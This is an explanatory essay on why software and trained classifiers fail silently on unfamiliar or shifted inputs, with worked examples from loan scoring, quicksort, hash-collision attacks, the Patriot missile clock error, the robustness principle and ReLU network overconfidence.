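# Why software fails silently on unfamiliar inputs, and whether it can detect that its inputs have changed

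## When is an input out of distribution, and when does software fail silently?

Engineers design and test software for inputs of an expected kind, but the inputs it receives in use can differ. A supplier may change a file format, a camera lens may fog up, or a lender may start to take customers from abroad. An input is *out of distribution* (OOD) when it comes from a source other than the one the developers had in mind. *Distribution shift* is a broader term for any difference between the pattern of inputs and correct answers that developers expected and the pattern that occurs in use. In both situations, many programs keep producing output without an error or warning, so the people who rely on it have no particular reason to doubt it.

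Take a program that scores loan applications. It reads an applicant's age, income, debt and country, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the applicant will default. Engineers fitted the weights to several years of past loans. Then, in one week, four things happen:

- (a) A clerk types "forty thousand" into the income field.
- (b) Another clerk enters an age of 400.
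- (c) A perfectly plausible applicant applies from Portugal, and the past loans include nobody from Portugal.
- (d) The share of applicants under 25 rises from 10% to 40%, though each of them looks like young applicants the lender already knows.

The program cannot multiply words by a weight, so in many programming languages it stops with an error. The age of 400 is a number, so the multiplication goes through. Suppose that each year of age lowers the log-odds of default (the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment) by 0.03. If the program gives an applicant a 10% risk at age 40, it would give the same applicant a risk of about two in a million at age 400. A one-line check on the age would have prevented this. Both entries break a *precondition*, a requirement on a single input that a program can check, such as its type or range.

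The Portuguese applicant breaks no such rule, so what happens next depends on how the software is set to handle unknown countries. Programs often turn a country into numbers by giving every known country its own column, with a 1 in the column for the applicant's country and a 0 in the others. scikit-learn's *OneHotEncoder*, a component of a Python library for machine learning, does this and by default raises an error when it encounters a country absent from the data. Under the setting "ignore", it writes zeros in every column without an error; under "warn", it issues a warning before it substitutes a value. The library also allows engineers to drop one country's column, because redundant columns can upset some linear models. A row of zeros then stands for the dropped country, so under "ignore" the Portuguese applicant gets exactly that country's score. By default, a related library, category_encoders,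 encodes unseen categories like any other value and raises no error.

Countries are easy to check, because an engineer can list the known ones and make the list a precondition. It is harder to catch an unfamiliar combination of valid values. A 19-year-old with a very high income and no debt may pass the checks on every field and still resemble no past borrower. Looking at applicants one at a time won't reveal the increase in those under 25, because only the proportions have changed.

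### The expected distribution and its support

The *expected distribution* is the set of inputs, with their frequencies, for which developers designed, tested or trained a program. If x is an input (here, the four fields) and y is the right answer, or *label* (here, whether the applicant defaults), p(x) describes how often each kind of applicant appears, and p(y|x) describes how likely each answer is for an applicant with details x.

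The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur, however rarely. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the set where the probability density is above zero, and applies it to inputs and answers together. A rare input can therefore still be in distribution. For example, a 97-year-old applicant may be the only one this year and still belong to the expected distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about outliers, which may come from a part of the training data with few examples.

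The right repair depends partly on whether the support has changed. Importance weighting, a common remedy for shift, weights each past loan by how much more common its kind has become. If applicants under 25 go from 10% to 40%, each young borrower in the old data counts as four and each older borrower as two thirds of one. This works as long as the old data cover every kind of current applicant. For Portugal, there are no past loans to reweight. Fang and colleagues prove that in such cases the reweighted estimate of the model's average loss is always below the true value, because it omits the loss on inputs outside the old support.

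The same distinction applies in credit risk. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, separates loan products and sales channels that have no earlier counterpart from changes in the mix of existing ones. Reweighting can correct for a changed mix, but a new product has no benchmark and needs to be monitored separately. Although Wang tested the scheme only on simulated data, the distinction does not depend on the simulations.

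The term "out of distribution" means little until someone has specified the distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, start from the operational design domain, the written limits within which engineers claim that a system is safe, such as a maximum wind speed. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese traffic sign is outside this domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the car's model may never have learned the sign from the few images available. The lender's model could have the same gap if the lender accepts Portuguese applicants but has none in its data.

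### Covariate, label and concept shift

Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sort distribution shifts by which part of the distribution moves and which part stays put.

In *covariate shift*, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. The influx of young applicants is an example if a young applicant with given details is as likely to default as before. The overall default rate can still change. If 12% of applicants under 25 default and 4% of the others do, an increase in the young share from 10% to 40% raises the overall rate from 4.8% to 7.2%.

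In *label shift*, p(y) changes while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs for each answer, stays the same. Suppose a recession doubles the default rate from 5% to 10%, while defaulters as a group look the same as before, and so do repayers. An applicant whose details are four times as common among defaulters as among repayers then goes from a 17% risk of default to a 31% risk. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), which tracked lending data from a 2015 baseline, uses "label drift" for any change in the default rate. That definition is looser than the one here, since covariate shift alone can change the default rate, as the example of the young applicants shows.

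In *concept shift*, the right answer for a given input changes. This means p(y|x) changes, while in the pure case p(x) stays the same. In *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a data scientist at a large bank describes Kenyan lending customers who worked out that frequent transactions raise their credit limit and could then act on it. Frequent transactions had been evidence of a reliable borrower, but now they partly reflected customers' knowledge of the formula. The bank responded by adding inputs that cap how far a customer can push the limit. Because pure concept shift doesn't change the distribution of inputs, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) lists it as undetectable without labels.

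Real shifts usually mix these categories. The Kenyan customers also made more transactions, so p(x) changed too. Faults in the software that prepares the data make the categories even harder to separate. Hodge and colleagues list a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit as a cause of covariate shift, and it would change how often each temperature is recorded. But a recorded 30 would also stand for a different actual temperature, so the right answer for that input may change too, which would make the fault partly a concept shift by the definitions above.

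### Crashes, error messages and silence

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) classifies failures by what goes wrong (the content of the output, its timing, or a complete halt) and, separately, by whether the system signals the failure to its users.

A crash is a halt. The scoring program stops at "forty thousand" and the clerk gets no score. With an error message, a better-behaved program rejects that one application, names the faulty field and moves on to the next. Both are a nuisance, but neither puts a wrong score in the file. A *silent failure* does: it is a wrong or much worse result that a program delivers with no error, warning or other signal. The loan to the 400-year-old is one. (Avižienis et al. use "silent failure" for nearly the reverse, a system that delivers nothing at all. A wrong answer without a warning is, in their terms,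 an unsignaled content failure.)

Slow degradation is harder to classify, whether accuracy gradually falls or each score takes a little longer as the customer database grows. Suppose the lender's model loses half a percentage point of accuracy a month. No single result looks wrong, and any month's loss may be tolerable, but after two years the model has lost twelve points. If nobody was measuring accuracy, the degradation became a silent failure when the total loss exceeded what the lender was prepared to accept.

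*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that even subtle shifts can lead to incorrect outputs with high confidence, so a wrong output may show no sign of uncertainty.

### How to measure a detector

An *OOD detector* gives each input a score, higher for less familiar inputs, and flags inputs that score above a threshold. Its *false alarm rate* is the share of familiar inputs it flags, and its *detection rate* is the share of unfamiliar inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so either one means little without the other.

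AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots detection rate against false alarm rate) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) states that ties count as half. If three familiar applicants score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.5 and 0.9, the unfamiliar applicant scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with an expected 0.5 for random scores.

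*What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that a high AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when unfamiliar inputs are rare. For example, if one applicant in a thousand is unfamiliar, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate will correctly flag 95 out of 100,000 applicants and wrongly flag 4,995. Fewer than 2% of its alarms are genuine, so the staff who check them will probably stop reading them.

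The *false positive rate at 95%*, or FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Lower is better. The name confuses people because "positive" here means "accepted as familiar", so a false positive is a missed detection rather than a false alarm. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses this definition. Other work, including *What Information Matters?*, instead sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs, and reports the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged. The same detector could score 40% under one definition and 70% under the other. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that studies cite each other and switch between the two definitions without saying so, which makes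 it risky to compare figures across papers.

To notice a change in proportions, the lender needs a *shift detector*, which examines a batch or stream of inputs, usually with a statistical test. Suppose that 10% of applicants have always been under 25, but 30 of the 200 in today's batch are. The test calculates how often a batch would be at least this far from the expected 20 if nothing had changed, which is about 2% of the time. It reports a change if this figure is below the *significance level*, a cut-off that the lender chose beforehand. The cut-off is often 5%, in which case the test reports a change here.

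The significance level is thus the false alarm rate the lender accepts. At 5%, one test a day produces about 18 false alarms a year even if the applicants never change. A result above the cut-off does not prove that the applicants are unchanged, since the batch may have been too small to reveal a difference. A statistically significant change can also be too small to matter much. With a million applicants, the test would easily detect a rise from 10% to 10.1%.

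Wang's procedure for credit models distinguishes whether a decline in performance is statistically significant from whether it is large. It compares how well the model separates good borrowers from bad now and in an earlier period, and it resamples both sets of loans many times to estimate how much the difference varies by chance. This gives a 95% interval for the decline. If the interval includes zero, the reviewers do nothing further. They look for a cause only if the whole interval lies beyond a limit the bank set in advance.

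### Unfamiliar, changed or wrong

Whether an input is unfamiliar, whether the distribution has changed, and whether the output is now wrong are three separate questions, though people often treat them as one. In the loan program, the Portuguese applicant is unfamiliar, but the score may still be good if borrowers in Portugal behave like those elsewhere. The extra young applicants change the distribution, though none of them is unfamiliar. A customer who has learned to game the formula can look ordinary and still get a wrong score.

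Li and colleagues argue that many OOD detectors measure whether a model is uncertain, or whether its internal representation of the input is far from those it produced in training, rather than whether the input is out of distribution. A model trained only on cats and dogs may classify an aeroplane as one of the two with high confidence, in which case a detector that measures uncertainty would miss it.

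Detecting that the distribution has changed does not establish whether the change is a problem. *When to Trust a PFN* separates *harmful* shifts, which lower accuracy, from *benign* ones, which preserve or even improve it. For example, a lender's predictions might improve if more applicants had long, steady work histories. To check this directly, the lender needs to know who repaid, but a default eighteen months into a loan is evidence about a score that is already a year and a half old. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) write in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that operators usually monitor the inputs instead because labels are late or missing, even though a shift in the inputs does not by itself show how the model's performance has changed.

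## Why do ordinary programs raise no error when their inputs change?

A program raises an error only when an operation has no defined result or an input fails a check that a programmer wrote. That is why the loan program stopped at "forty thousand" but accepted an age of 400.

Language designers have even assigned results to some operations that look as if they should fail. In Java, for instance, adding 1 to the largest standard integer, 2,147,483,647, gives −2,147,483,648, and dividing 1.0 by 0.0 gives "Infinity". In both cases the program carries on with the result. (The Ariane 5 rocket exploded on its first flight in 1996 after nearly the opposite happened, when its guidance software stopped at a number too large for its format.)

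Adding more checks of this kind would not help, because each one examines a single input, and a distribution is a property of many inputs. Any check that rejected the extra applicants under 25 would also have rejected good customers last year. To detect the change, the program would have to count applicants under 25 across applications and compare their share with the old 10%, but most functions keep no data between calls.

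The 10% would also have to be recorded somewhere in the program. A typical declaration specifies that income is a number, and the documentation may add that it must be positive, but neither records how often each income occurs. The expected distribution usually exists only in the test data, in the designers' heads, or in the choice of one algorithm over another. Some tools infer a program's normal values by observing its runs, but ordinary code doesn't include a record of those values.

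### Quicksort on a sorted list

The speed of quicksort, a widely used sorting algorithm, depends on an assumption that appears nowhere in the code. Quicksort picks one item as the *pivot*, compares every other item with it, and puts smaller items to its left and larger ones to its right. It then repeats this on each side until no side has more than one item. In the simplest version, the pivot is always the first item.

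When the numbers are 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7, the first pivot is 4, and six comparisons split the rest into 2, 1, 3 and 6, 5, 7. Two more comparisons sort each group, for a total of ten. When the same numbers are in order from 1 to 7, the first pivot is 1. Nothing is smaller, so six comparisons remove only one item. The next pivot, 2, takes five comparisons, and so on, for a total of 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21.

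The gap widens quickly as the list grows. Sorting n shuffled items takes roughly 2n ln n comparisons on average, or about 28 million for a million items (the exact average is nearer 25 million). Sorting n items that are already in order takes n(n − 1)/2, or about 500 billion for a million items. On a machine that makes 100 million comparisons a second, the shuffled list takes about a quarter of a second and the sorted list takes about 83 minutes. Both runs return a correct list with no warning. A test on a thousand sorted items probably wouldn't expose the problem, since it would finish in five thousandths of a second.

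A crude version of quicksort, which calls itself for both sides of every split, might at least crash on sorted input. A million sorted items produce nearly a million nested calls, which can exhaust the memory set aside for them. *Introspective Sorting and Selection Algorithms* (Musser, 1997) starts from a version that avoids this. It calls itself only for the smaller side and handles the larger side in a loop, so a million items never produce more than about 20 nested calls. This is an improvement, but it also removes the crash, which was the only symptom that would have stopped the program.

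Quicksort is considered fast because of its average running time over uniformly distributed inputs, where every order of the items is equally likely. Under that assumption, a sorted list of even 20 items would occur about once in 2.4 quintillion runs. In practice, sorted lists are common. A program may sort a file that another program has already sorted, or add ten records to a sorted file and sort it again. Sorted lists are therefore inside the support of the expected distribution, but they occur more often than expected. In the terms used for the loan applicants, this is covariate shift, because the right answer for each list stays the same.

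A common fix is to use the median of the first, middle and last items as the pivot, which splits a sorted list evenly. But Musser constructs orderings, which he calls "median-of-3 killers", in which each split removes only a couple of items, so the running time is again quadratic (it grows with the square of the length). He concedes that these orderings are less likely in real use than nearly sorted lists, though he questions whether likelihood should be judged by a uniform distribution. Some theorists prefer a distribution that gives more weight to sequences that, like much real data, a short program can generate. Quicksort's average time is quadratic under that distribution too. Whether quicksort is fast on average therefore depends on its inputs as much as on its code.

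### Counting the program's own work

Musser's solution, *introsort*, counts how many levels of splitting it has done instead of checking what kind of list it has received. If the splits are even, a list of n items needs about log₂ n levels, or about 20 for a million items. Introsort rounds log₂ n down and doubles it to set a limit, which is 38 levels for a million items. If part of the list reaches that limit, introsort sorts what is left of that part with heapsort, a method that is usually slower but takes time proportional to n log n for any order of items.

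If introsort used the first item as the pivot, it would reach its limit after 38 splits on a million sorted items and switch to heapsort. The splits would take at most 38 million comparisons and heapsort about 40 million more, for a total under 80 million, compared with 500 billion for quicksort alone. On a sequence of 100,000 items designed to slow down median-of-3 quicksort, Musser found that introsort took about 1/200 of the time. On random lists the two performed almost the same number of operations, so the protection adds almost no work when the inputs are as expected.

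Introsort's counter can raise false alarms. Musser builds "two-faced" lists that begin like a killer sequence and then continue in random order. On these lists, introsort switches to heapsort just as the difficult part ends, and finishes later than quicksort would have. This does little harm because heapsort still sorts the list correctly in reasonable time. A false alarm would do much more harm in a system that responds by shutting down or calling an engineer.

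Introsort tracks one number about its own behavior instead of estimating the input distribution. This works because the number's normal value can be calculated in advance, without past data, and because the fallback works for every input. The loan program has neither advantage. It performs the same few multiplications and additions for the applicant from Portugal as for everyone else, so counting its operations would not distinguish a bad score from a good one. Introsort also switches to its fallback without reporting it, so someone who wanted to know that the lists had changed would have to add a line of code to record each switch.

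### Keys chosen to collide

Hash tables, which many programs use to look things up by name, depend on a similar assumption. A hash table stores items in numbered buckets, and a *hash function* converts each item's key, such as a customer's name, into a number that determines its bucket. If the keys spread evenly, each bucket holds only an item or two, and a lookup takes about the same time however large the table gets. If all the keys fall into one bucket, the program has to search through the earlier items every time it adds a new one, so the total work is quadratic, as it was for quicksort.

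Random keys almost never all fall into the same bucket. With 1,000 buckets, the chance that ten keys do so is one in 10²⁷. But an attacker who knows the hash function can choose keys that collide. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) demonstrated this on several widely used programs. In one experiment, Crosby and Wallach prepared about 90,000 short strings of letters that all had the same hash value in version 5.6.1 of the programming language Perl. Loading them into a hash table took 6,506 seconds, or nearly two hours. Version 5.8.0, which had a different hash function, loaded the same strings in under two seconds.

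Inspecting the inputs would therefore not have helped much. Each string was a valid key and was unusual only in relation to one particular hash function. A second set of strings, prepared for version 5.8.0, produced the reverse result.

Crosby and Wallach also attacked Bro, a program that monitors network traffic for intrusions. Bro normally processed about 1,200 packets a second on their machine, but only 24 a second when they sent colliding packets. As it fell behind, the operating system discarded packets that Bro had not yet examined. An attack using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem made Bro miss 71% of its traffic. The slowdown led to wrong results, since Bro would not have detected an intrusion hidden in the discarded packets.

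One of the two proposed kinds of remedy is for the program to detect that it is doing far too much work and change course. Daniel Bernstein's DNS cache, which stores the addresses of websites, already did this in 2003. Like introsort, it counted its own steps, and after following a chain of 100 entries in one bucket, it stopped searching and treated the item as absent. A false alarm caused an unnecessary request to another server.

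The other remedy is to make the worst case unpredictable. If the program picks a random number at startup and mixes it into the hash function, an attacker can no longer work out in advance which keys will collide. The spread of keys across buckets then depends on a random choice that the program makes itself, so the programmer needn't assume anything about the people who supply the keys. (Quicksort can likewise choose its pivots at random, although Musser found this slower in practice than introsort.)

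Random seeds have been standard for years, yet the weakness keeps returning. NVD's *CVE-2025-27209 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, reports that a new string hash reintroduced it in version 24 of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers. *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8* (Cheung, 2026) describes another case, which the Node.js developers fixed in March 2026. By then, Node.js used a random seed to hash ordinary strings, but it hashed strings that looked like whole numbers with a separate function that had no seed. A test with everyday keys would have passed in both cases, because the hash tables still returned the right items.

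### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

Quicksort and hash tables may slow down when their inputs change, but they still return correct answers, whereas a change in how the Patriot missile system was used led to a wrong one. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, attributed the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

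After the Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will appear next and examines only that area, the *range gate*. The prediction depends on the missile's velocity and on the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second since startup as a whole number, so the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as 1/3 does in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it used a value that was slightly too small. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculates that the value was too small by about one part in a million (2⁻²⁰).

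An error of one part in a million is tiny after a minute, but it is a fraction of the whole time since startup. GAO gives these figures:

| Hours since startup | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

(The distances imply a missile traveling at 2,000 meters a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives for a Scud elsewhere, the last figure would be about 575 meters.) According to the Patriot's project office, the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%. Israeli data showed a shift of 20% after eight hours, so the system would reach the limit after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

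Skeel points out a gap in this explanation. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are too small by the same fraction, the difference between them is also wrong by only one part in a million, which would not have mattered. He reports that when programmers modified the software to handle fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate way to convert the clock time, but did not insert it in all of the half dozen or so places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the full clock error remained in the result. Skeel does not name his source, but his argument that two equal errors would have canceled is sound. If he is right, an incomplete update for faster targets made the system vulnerable to longer running times.

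The Patriot's designers built it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles that flew at up to about Mach 2. They expected it to move often and operate for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, it operated from permanent positions against missiles flying at about Mach 5.

Nothing in the calculation could have raised an error. Multiplying a large count by a slightly wrong constant gives an ordinary number, and a range gate in the wrong part of the sky is still a valid range gate. The system treated an object inside the gate as confirmation of a Scud, so to operators an empty gate looked the same as the routine, correct result after a false first detection.

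This change would have been easy to check for, unlike a change in the mix of loan applicants, because the number of hours since startup is a single value that a program can compare with a limit. But nobody had worked out the limit. The project office received the Israeli data on February 11, and GAO found that Army officials did not use it to determine how long a battery could safely run. They assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more. On February 21 the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

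The data came from Israel because the Patriot had no built-in recorder and Israeli commanders had attached external ones. American commanders declined to do the same because they feared the devices might shut the system down. It is unclear whether a correct clock would have saved the 28 soldiers, since, as Skeel notes, critics seriously doubted whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. But the battery would at least have had a chance to engage the missile.

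### The robustness principle

In these cases the missing check was an oversight or seemed unnecessary, but designers of network software have sometimes left checks out deliberately. The *robustness principle*, which the computer scientist Jon Postel included in a 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol, advises programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. Postel's reason was that different people might interpret the specification differently. On the early Internet, a program that rejected every unusual message would have been able to communicate with few others. A 1996 statement of the principle also recommends that programs, when in doubt, discard faulty input without returning an error message unless the specification requires one.

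*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) argues against having programs accept unexpected input and guess what the sender meant, though it still supports making programs able to survive bugs and attacks. It is number 9413 in the Requests for Comments (RFCs), a series in which Internet engineers publish standards and advice.

Suppose the lender's agreed file format allows only digits in the income field, but one broker sends "40,000". If the importer deletes the comma without reporting an error, the application goes through and the broker never learns of the mistake. Other brokers copy that broker's software, and soon the lender can't reject commas without losing business. Then a broker in Portugal, where the comma is the decimal mark, sends "40000,00". The importer deletes the comma and records an income of four million instead of 40,000.

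Thomson and Schinazi describe the same sequence in network protocols. Programs tolerate an error, more programs come to contain it, and eventually every new program has to accommodate it. One example is from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The standard allowed the opening message to end with an empty optional field, but some widely used servers closed the connection when it did. Browsers and other clients had to arrange their messages so that the last field was never empty, which became a requirement in practice although no specification included it.

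They argue that a protocol tends to settle into one of two stable states. If most existing programs are strict, a faulty newcomer fails at once and its developers fix it. If most are tolerant, the faulty newcomer works, and later programs have to tolerate it too. They therefore recommend that programs stop with an explicit error when they encounter a condition the specification does not cover, so that somebody notices the fault. (Programmers call the general approach of stopping early *fail-fast* design.)

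The principle's defenders had replied to an earlier, harsher draft, which claimed that for actively maintained protocols the principle "can, and should, be avoided". Deborah Brungard, who worked on routing (directing traffic between networks), objected in May 2019 that the draft blamed Postel for other people's sloppy programs. She wrote that routing engineers have rules for extending their protocols, and that they rely on the principle because they cannot replace all their equipment at once. In the same discussion, Kumari (2019), in *deprecating Postel's principle- considered harmful*, argued that a principle, unlike a law, calls for judgment. If programs ignored it completely, every bit would need a definition and a check, and protocols would become very hard to extend. But taking it literally would mean that he could send a hopelessly misspelled greeting and expect the recipient to handle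 it.

Kumari was replying to Barry Leiba, who thought that experience with email and the web favored strictness. Programs accepted badly formed messages, so people kept sending them, until it became difficult to tell even which character set a web page used. He argued that if programs had rejected these messages from the start, the faulty software would have been fixed or disappeared. But he also suggested that how strict to be depends on the part of the network, which might explain why he and Brungard disagreed.

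The 2023 document concedes some of this. Its title is milder than the draft's, which was *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle*, and it limits its advice to software that people can update. It also answers Kumari's worry about extensions. A good specification states in advance how programs should treat fields they do not recognize, so a strict program can handle new ones.

Its example from routing shows how this can work. The original rules for BGP, the protocol that networks use to tell each other which addresses they can reach, required a router to reset its connection after an invalid update. Many routers instead treated only the affected route as withdrawn. A later standard adopted that practice and gave precise rules for each type of error. Routers still tolerated errors, but engineers could now predict how they would respond. Even so, the Internet Architecture Board,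 the committee that published the document containing this example, approved that document broadly but not unanimously, because some engineers doubted that its advice applied everywhere.

Postel may have meant something narrower. *The Harmful Consequences of Postel's Maxim* quotes, at second hand, a recollection from someone who knew him that he was unhappy with people using the principle to excuse faulty software. On this account, he wanted programs to send only the commonly used part of a protocol but accept everything the protocol permits, however rare. The evidence is thin, but it is useful to distinguish rare inputs, which a program should handle, from invalid ones, which it may reject.

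Strict checking is the better policy when someone can fix the sender, because it exposes a fault before other programs depend on it. But it catches only input that breaks a written rule. A strict importer would have rejected "40,000", while a strict program would have accepted the sorted list, the colliding strings and the Patriot's clock count, because they were all valid inputs.

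## Why does a trained model answer confidently on inputs unlike its training data?

A trained model usually outputs a confidence level along with its answer, and this often stays high or even rises when an input is unfamiliar. The loan program gave 90% confidence that an applicant aged 40 would repay, but 99.9998% when the same applicant's age was changed to 400. Nothing in the past loans supported the higher figure, which came from the way the program turns scores into probabilities. Most classifiers (models that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes) do this in a similar way.

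### A choice with no "none of these"

A classifier calculates a score for each class and then usually applies the *softmax* function, which converts the scores into shares that add up to one. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

share of class k = e^(score of k) / (e^(score of 1) + … + e^(score of K))

The largest share is the model's confidence. Li and colleagues describe a classifier whose only classes are cat and dog. If such a classifier gives a picture a score of 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the shares are 0.73 and 0.27, so its confidence is 0.73.

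If the picture shows an aeroplane, the classifier still has to divide a total probability of 1 between "cat" and "dog". Two very low scores could indicate that the picture resembles neither, but softmax discards this information because it depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of −8 and −9 therefore give 0.73 and 0.27, just as scores of 2 and 1 do. The most uncertain output this classifier can give is an even split, which a picture of something halfway between a cat and a dog would also produce.

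### What training rewards

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its *loss*, a measure of error averaged over the training examples. For classifiers, the loss on one example is usually the negative logarithm of the share the model gives to the right class. A share of 0.73 gives a loss of 0.31, and a share of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01.

A feature reduces the training loss only if it helps separate the known classes. Cats and dogs both have fur, so a feature that detects fur would raise both scores equally and leave the loss unchanged. Training therefore doesn't push the model to use fur, even though a lack of fur is one of the easiest signs that an aeroplane is neither animal. But if most of the dogs were photographed on grass, detecting a green background does reduce the loss, and the model may classify an aeroplane on a grass runway as a dog.

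The loss also contains no term for aeroplanes. Two models that agree on every training picture have the same loss, even if one classifies aeroplanes with a confidence of 0.5 and the other with 0.999. Which model an engineer gets may depend on chance.

In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe how their team at Google trained fifty image classifiers on the same data with the same code, changing only the random seed. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The models performed almost equally well on the standard test images, but on some sets of blurred, pixelated or otherwise degraded images, their accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more. The team found similar variation in models for detecting eye disease when the photographs came from a type of camera absent from the training data. Testing on held-out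 images, as is usual, could not have shown which model to choose, because those images came from the same source as the training images.

### Far from the training data

In a *linear* model, each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input. Suppose the "cat" score for a picture is higher than the "dog" score by 1, which gives a confidence of 0.73. If every number in the input is multiplied by 5, the difference becomes 5 and the confidence 0.993. If every number is multiplied by 10, the confidence is 0.99995. (This leaves out any constant term in the scores, which does not grow with the input.)

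The brighter picture contains no more evidence of a cat than the original. The lender could have a similar problem if a supplier's file switched from dollars to cents, multiplying income and debt by 100. If those two fields had together added 1 to the log-odds of repayment, they would now add 100, and the computer would round the confidence to exactly 1.

Many neural networks consist of linear pieces. A *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), one of their most common components, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a tiny network calculates the difference between two classes' scores as ReLU(x) − 3 × ReLU(x − 2). As x goes from 0 to 2, the difference rises from 0 to 2. After that, it falls by 2 for every unit of x. At x = 10 it is −14, so the network is 99.9999% confident in the other class. If all the training examples lay between 0 and 3, that answer comes from extending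 the last straight piece, and nothing in the data determined it.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in general. For almost any input, multiplying it by a large enough number brings the confidence as close to 100% as one likes. The proof has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every score is a linear function plus a constant.
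2. As an input is scaled up, it moves along a straight line away from zero. The line cannot leave one of these regions and come back, because the regions are convex. There are finitely many of them, so the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. Within that last region, the differences between the scores grow in proportion to the scale, as they do in a linear model, and softmax turns the growing differences into a share that approaches one.

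The result covers networks with the usual kinds of layers, including convolutional ones, as long as no two classes have scores with identical slopes in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, since a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it. The requirement that inputs can grow without bound is more limiting. A recorded income can be arbitrarily large, at least when the file contains errors, but pixel brightness has a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images.

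Their experiments suggest that the problem also occurs with images. They scaled up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident in some class. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the median scale was only 1.5, and for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, it was 8.1. Most of the scaled images had pixels too bright to be valid. But when the researchers moved the pixels back into the valid range, every ordinary network they tested was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

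Realistic images gave less extreme results. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 95% confidence on new photographs of the kinds it was trained on, and 80% on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. Someone who saw "80%" beside an answer would be unlikely to guess that the network had no suitable class.

Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, would not help far from the training data. If the constant is 10, an input only has to be ten times as large to reach the same confidence. Hein and colleagues had more success by adding noise images to the training data and penalizing confidence on them, including on the nearby variants with the highest confidence they could find. This cut the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers to 26% without increasing its errors on familiar photographs, but its average confidence on photographs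 from a related dataset with different classes was still 76%. The network also still reached 99.9% confidence on scaled noise, though the median scale needed to reach it rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

Not every classifier behaves this way. Hein and colleagues also prove that if scores depend on the distance to stored training points and fade to zero far from all of them, the classes' shares become nearly equal. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ReLU network but adds an extra class, which in effect means "none of these", and proves that this class outweighs the original ones far from the data.

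### What a Bayesian last layer repairs

An ordinary network has one value for each weight, although other values would have fitted the training data nearly as well. Networks with these other values mostly agree near the data but diverge far from it. A *Bayesian* method averages the predictions over many plausible sets of weights, which makes it less confident where they disagree. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that, for two classes, averaging over only the last layer's weights is enough to fix the overconfidence.

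They describe those weights by a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) instead of a single value. If m is the average difference between the two scores and v is its variance, the approximate confidence is what the ordinary formula gives for a difference of

m / √(1 + πv/8)

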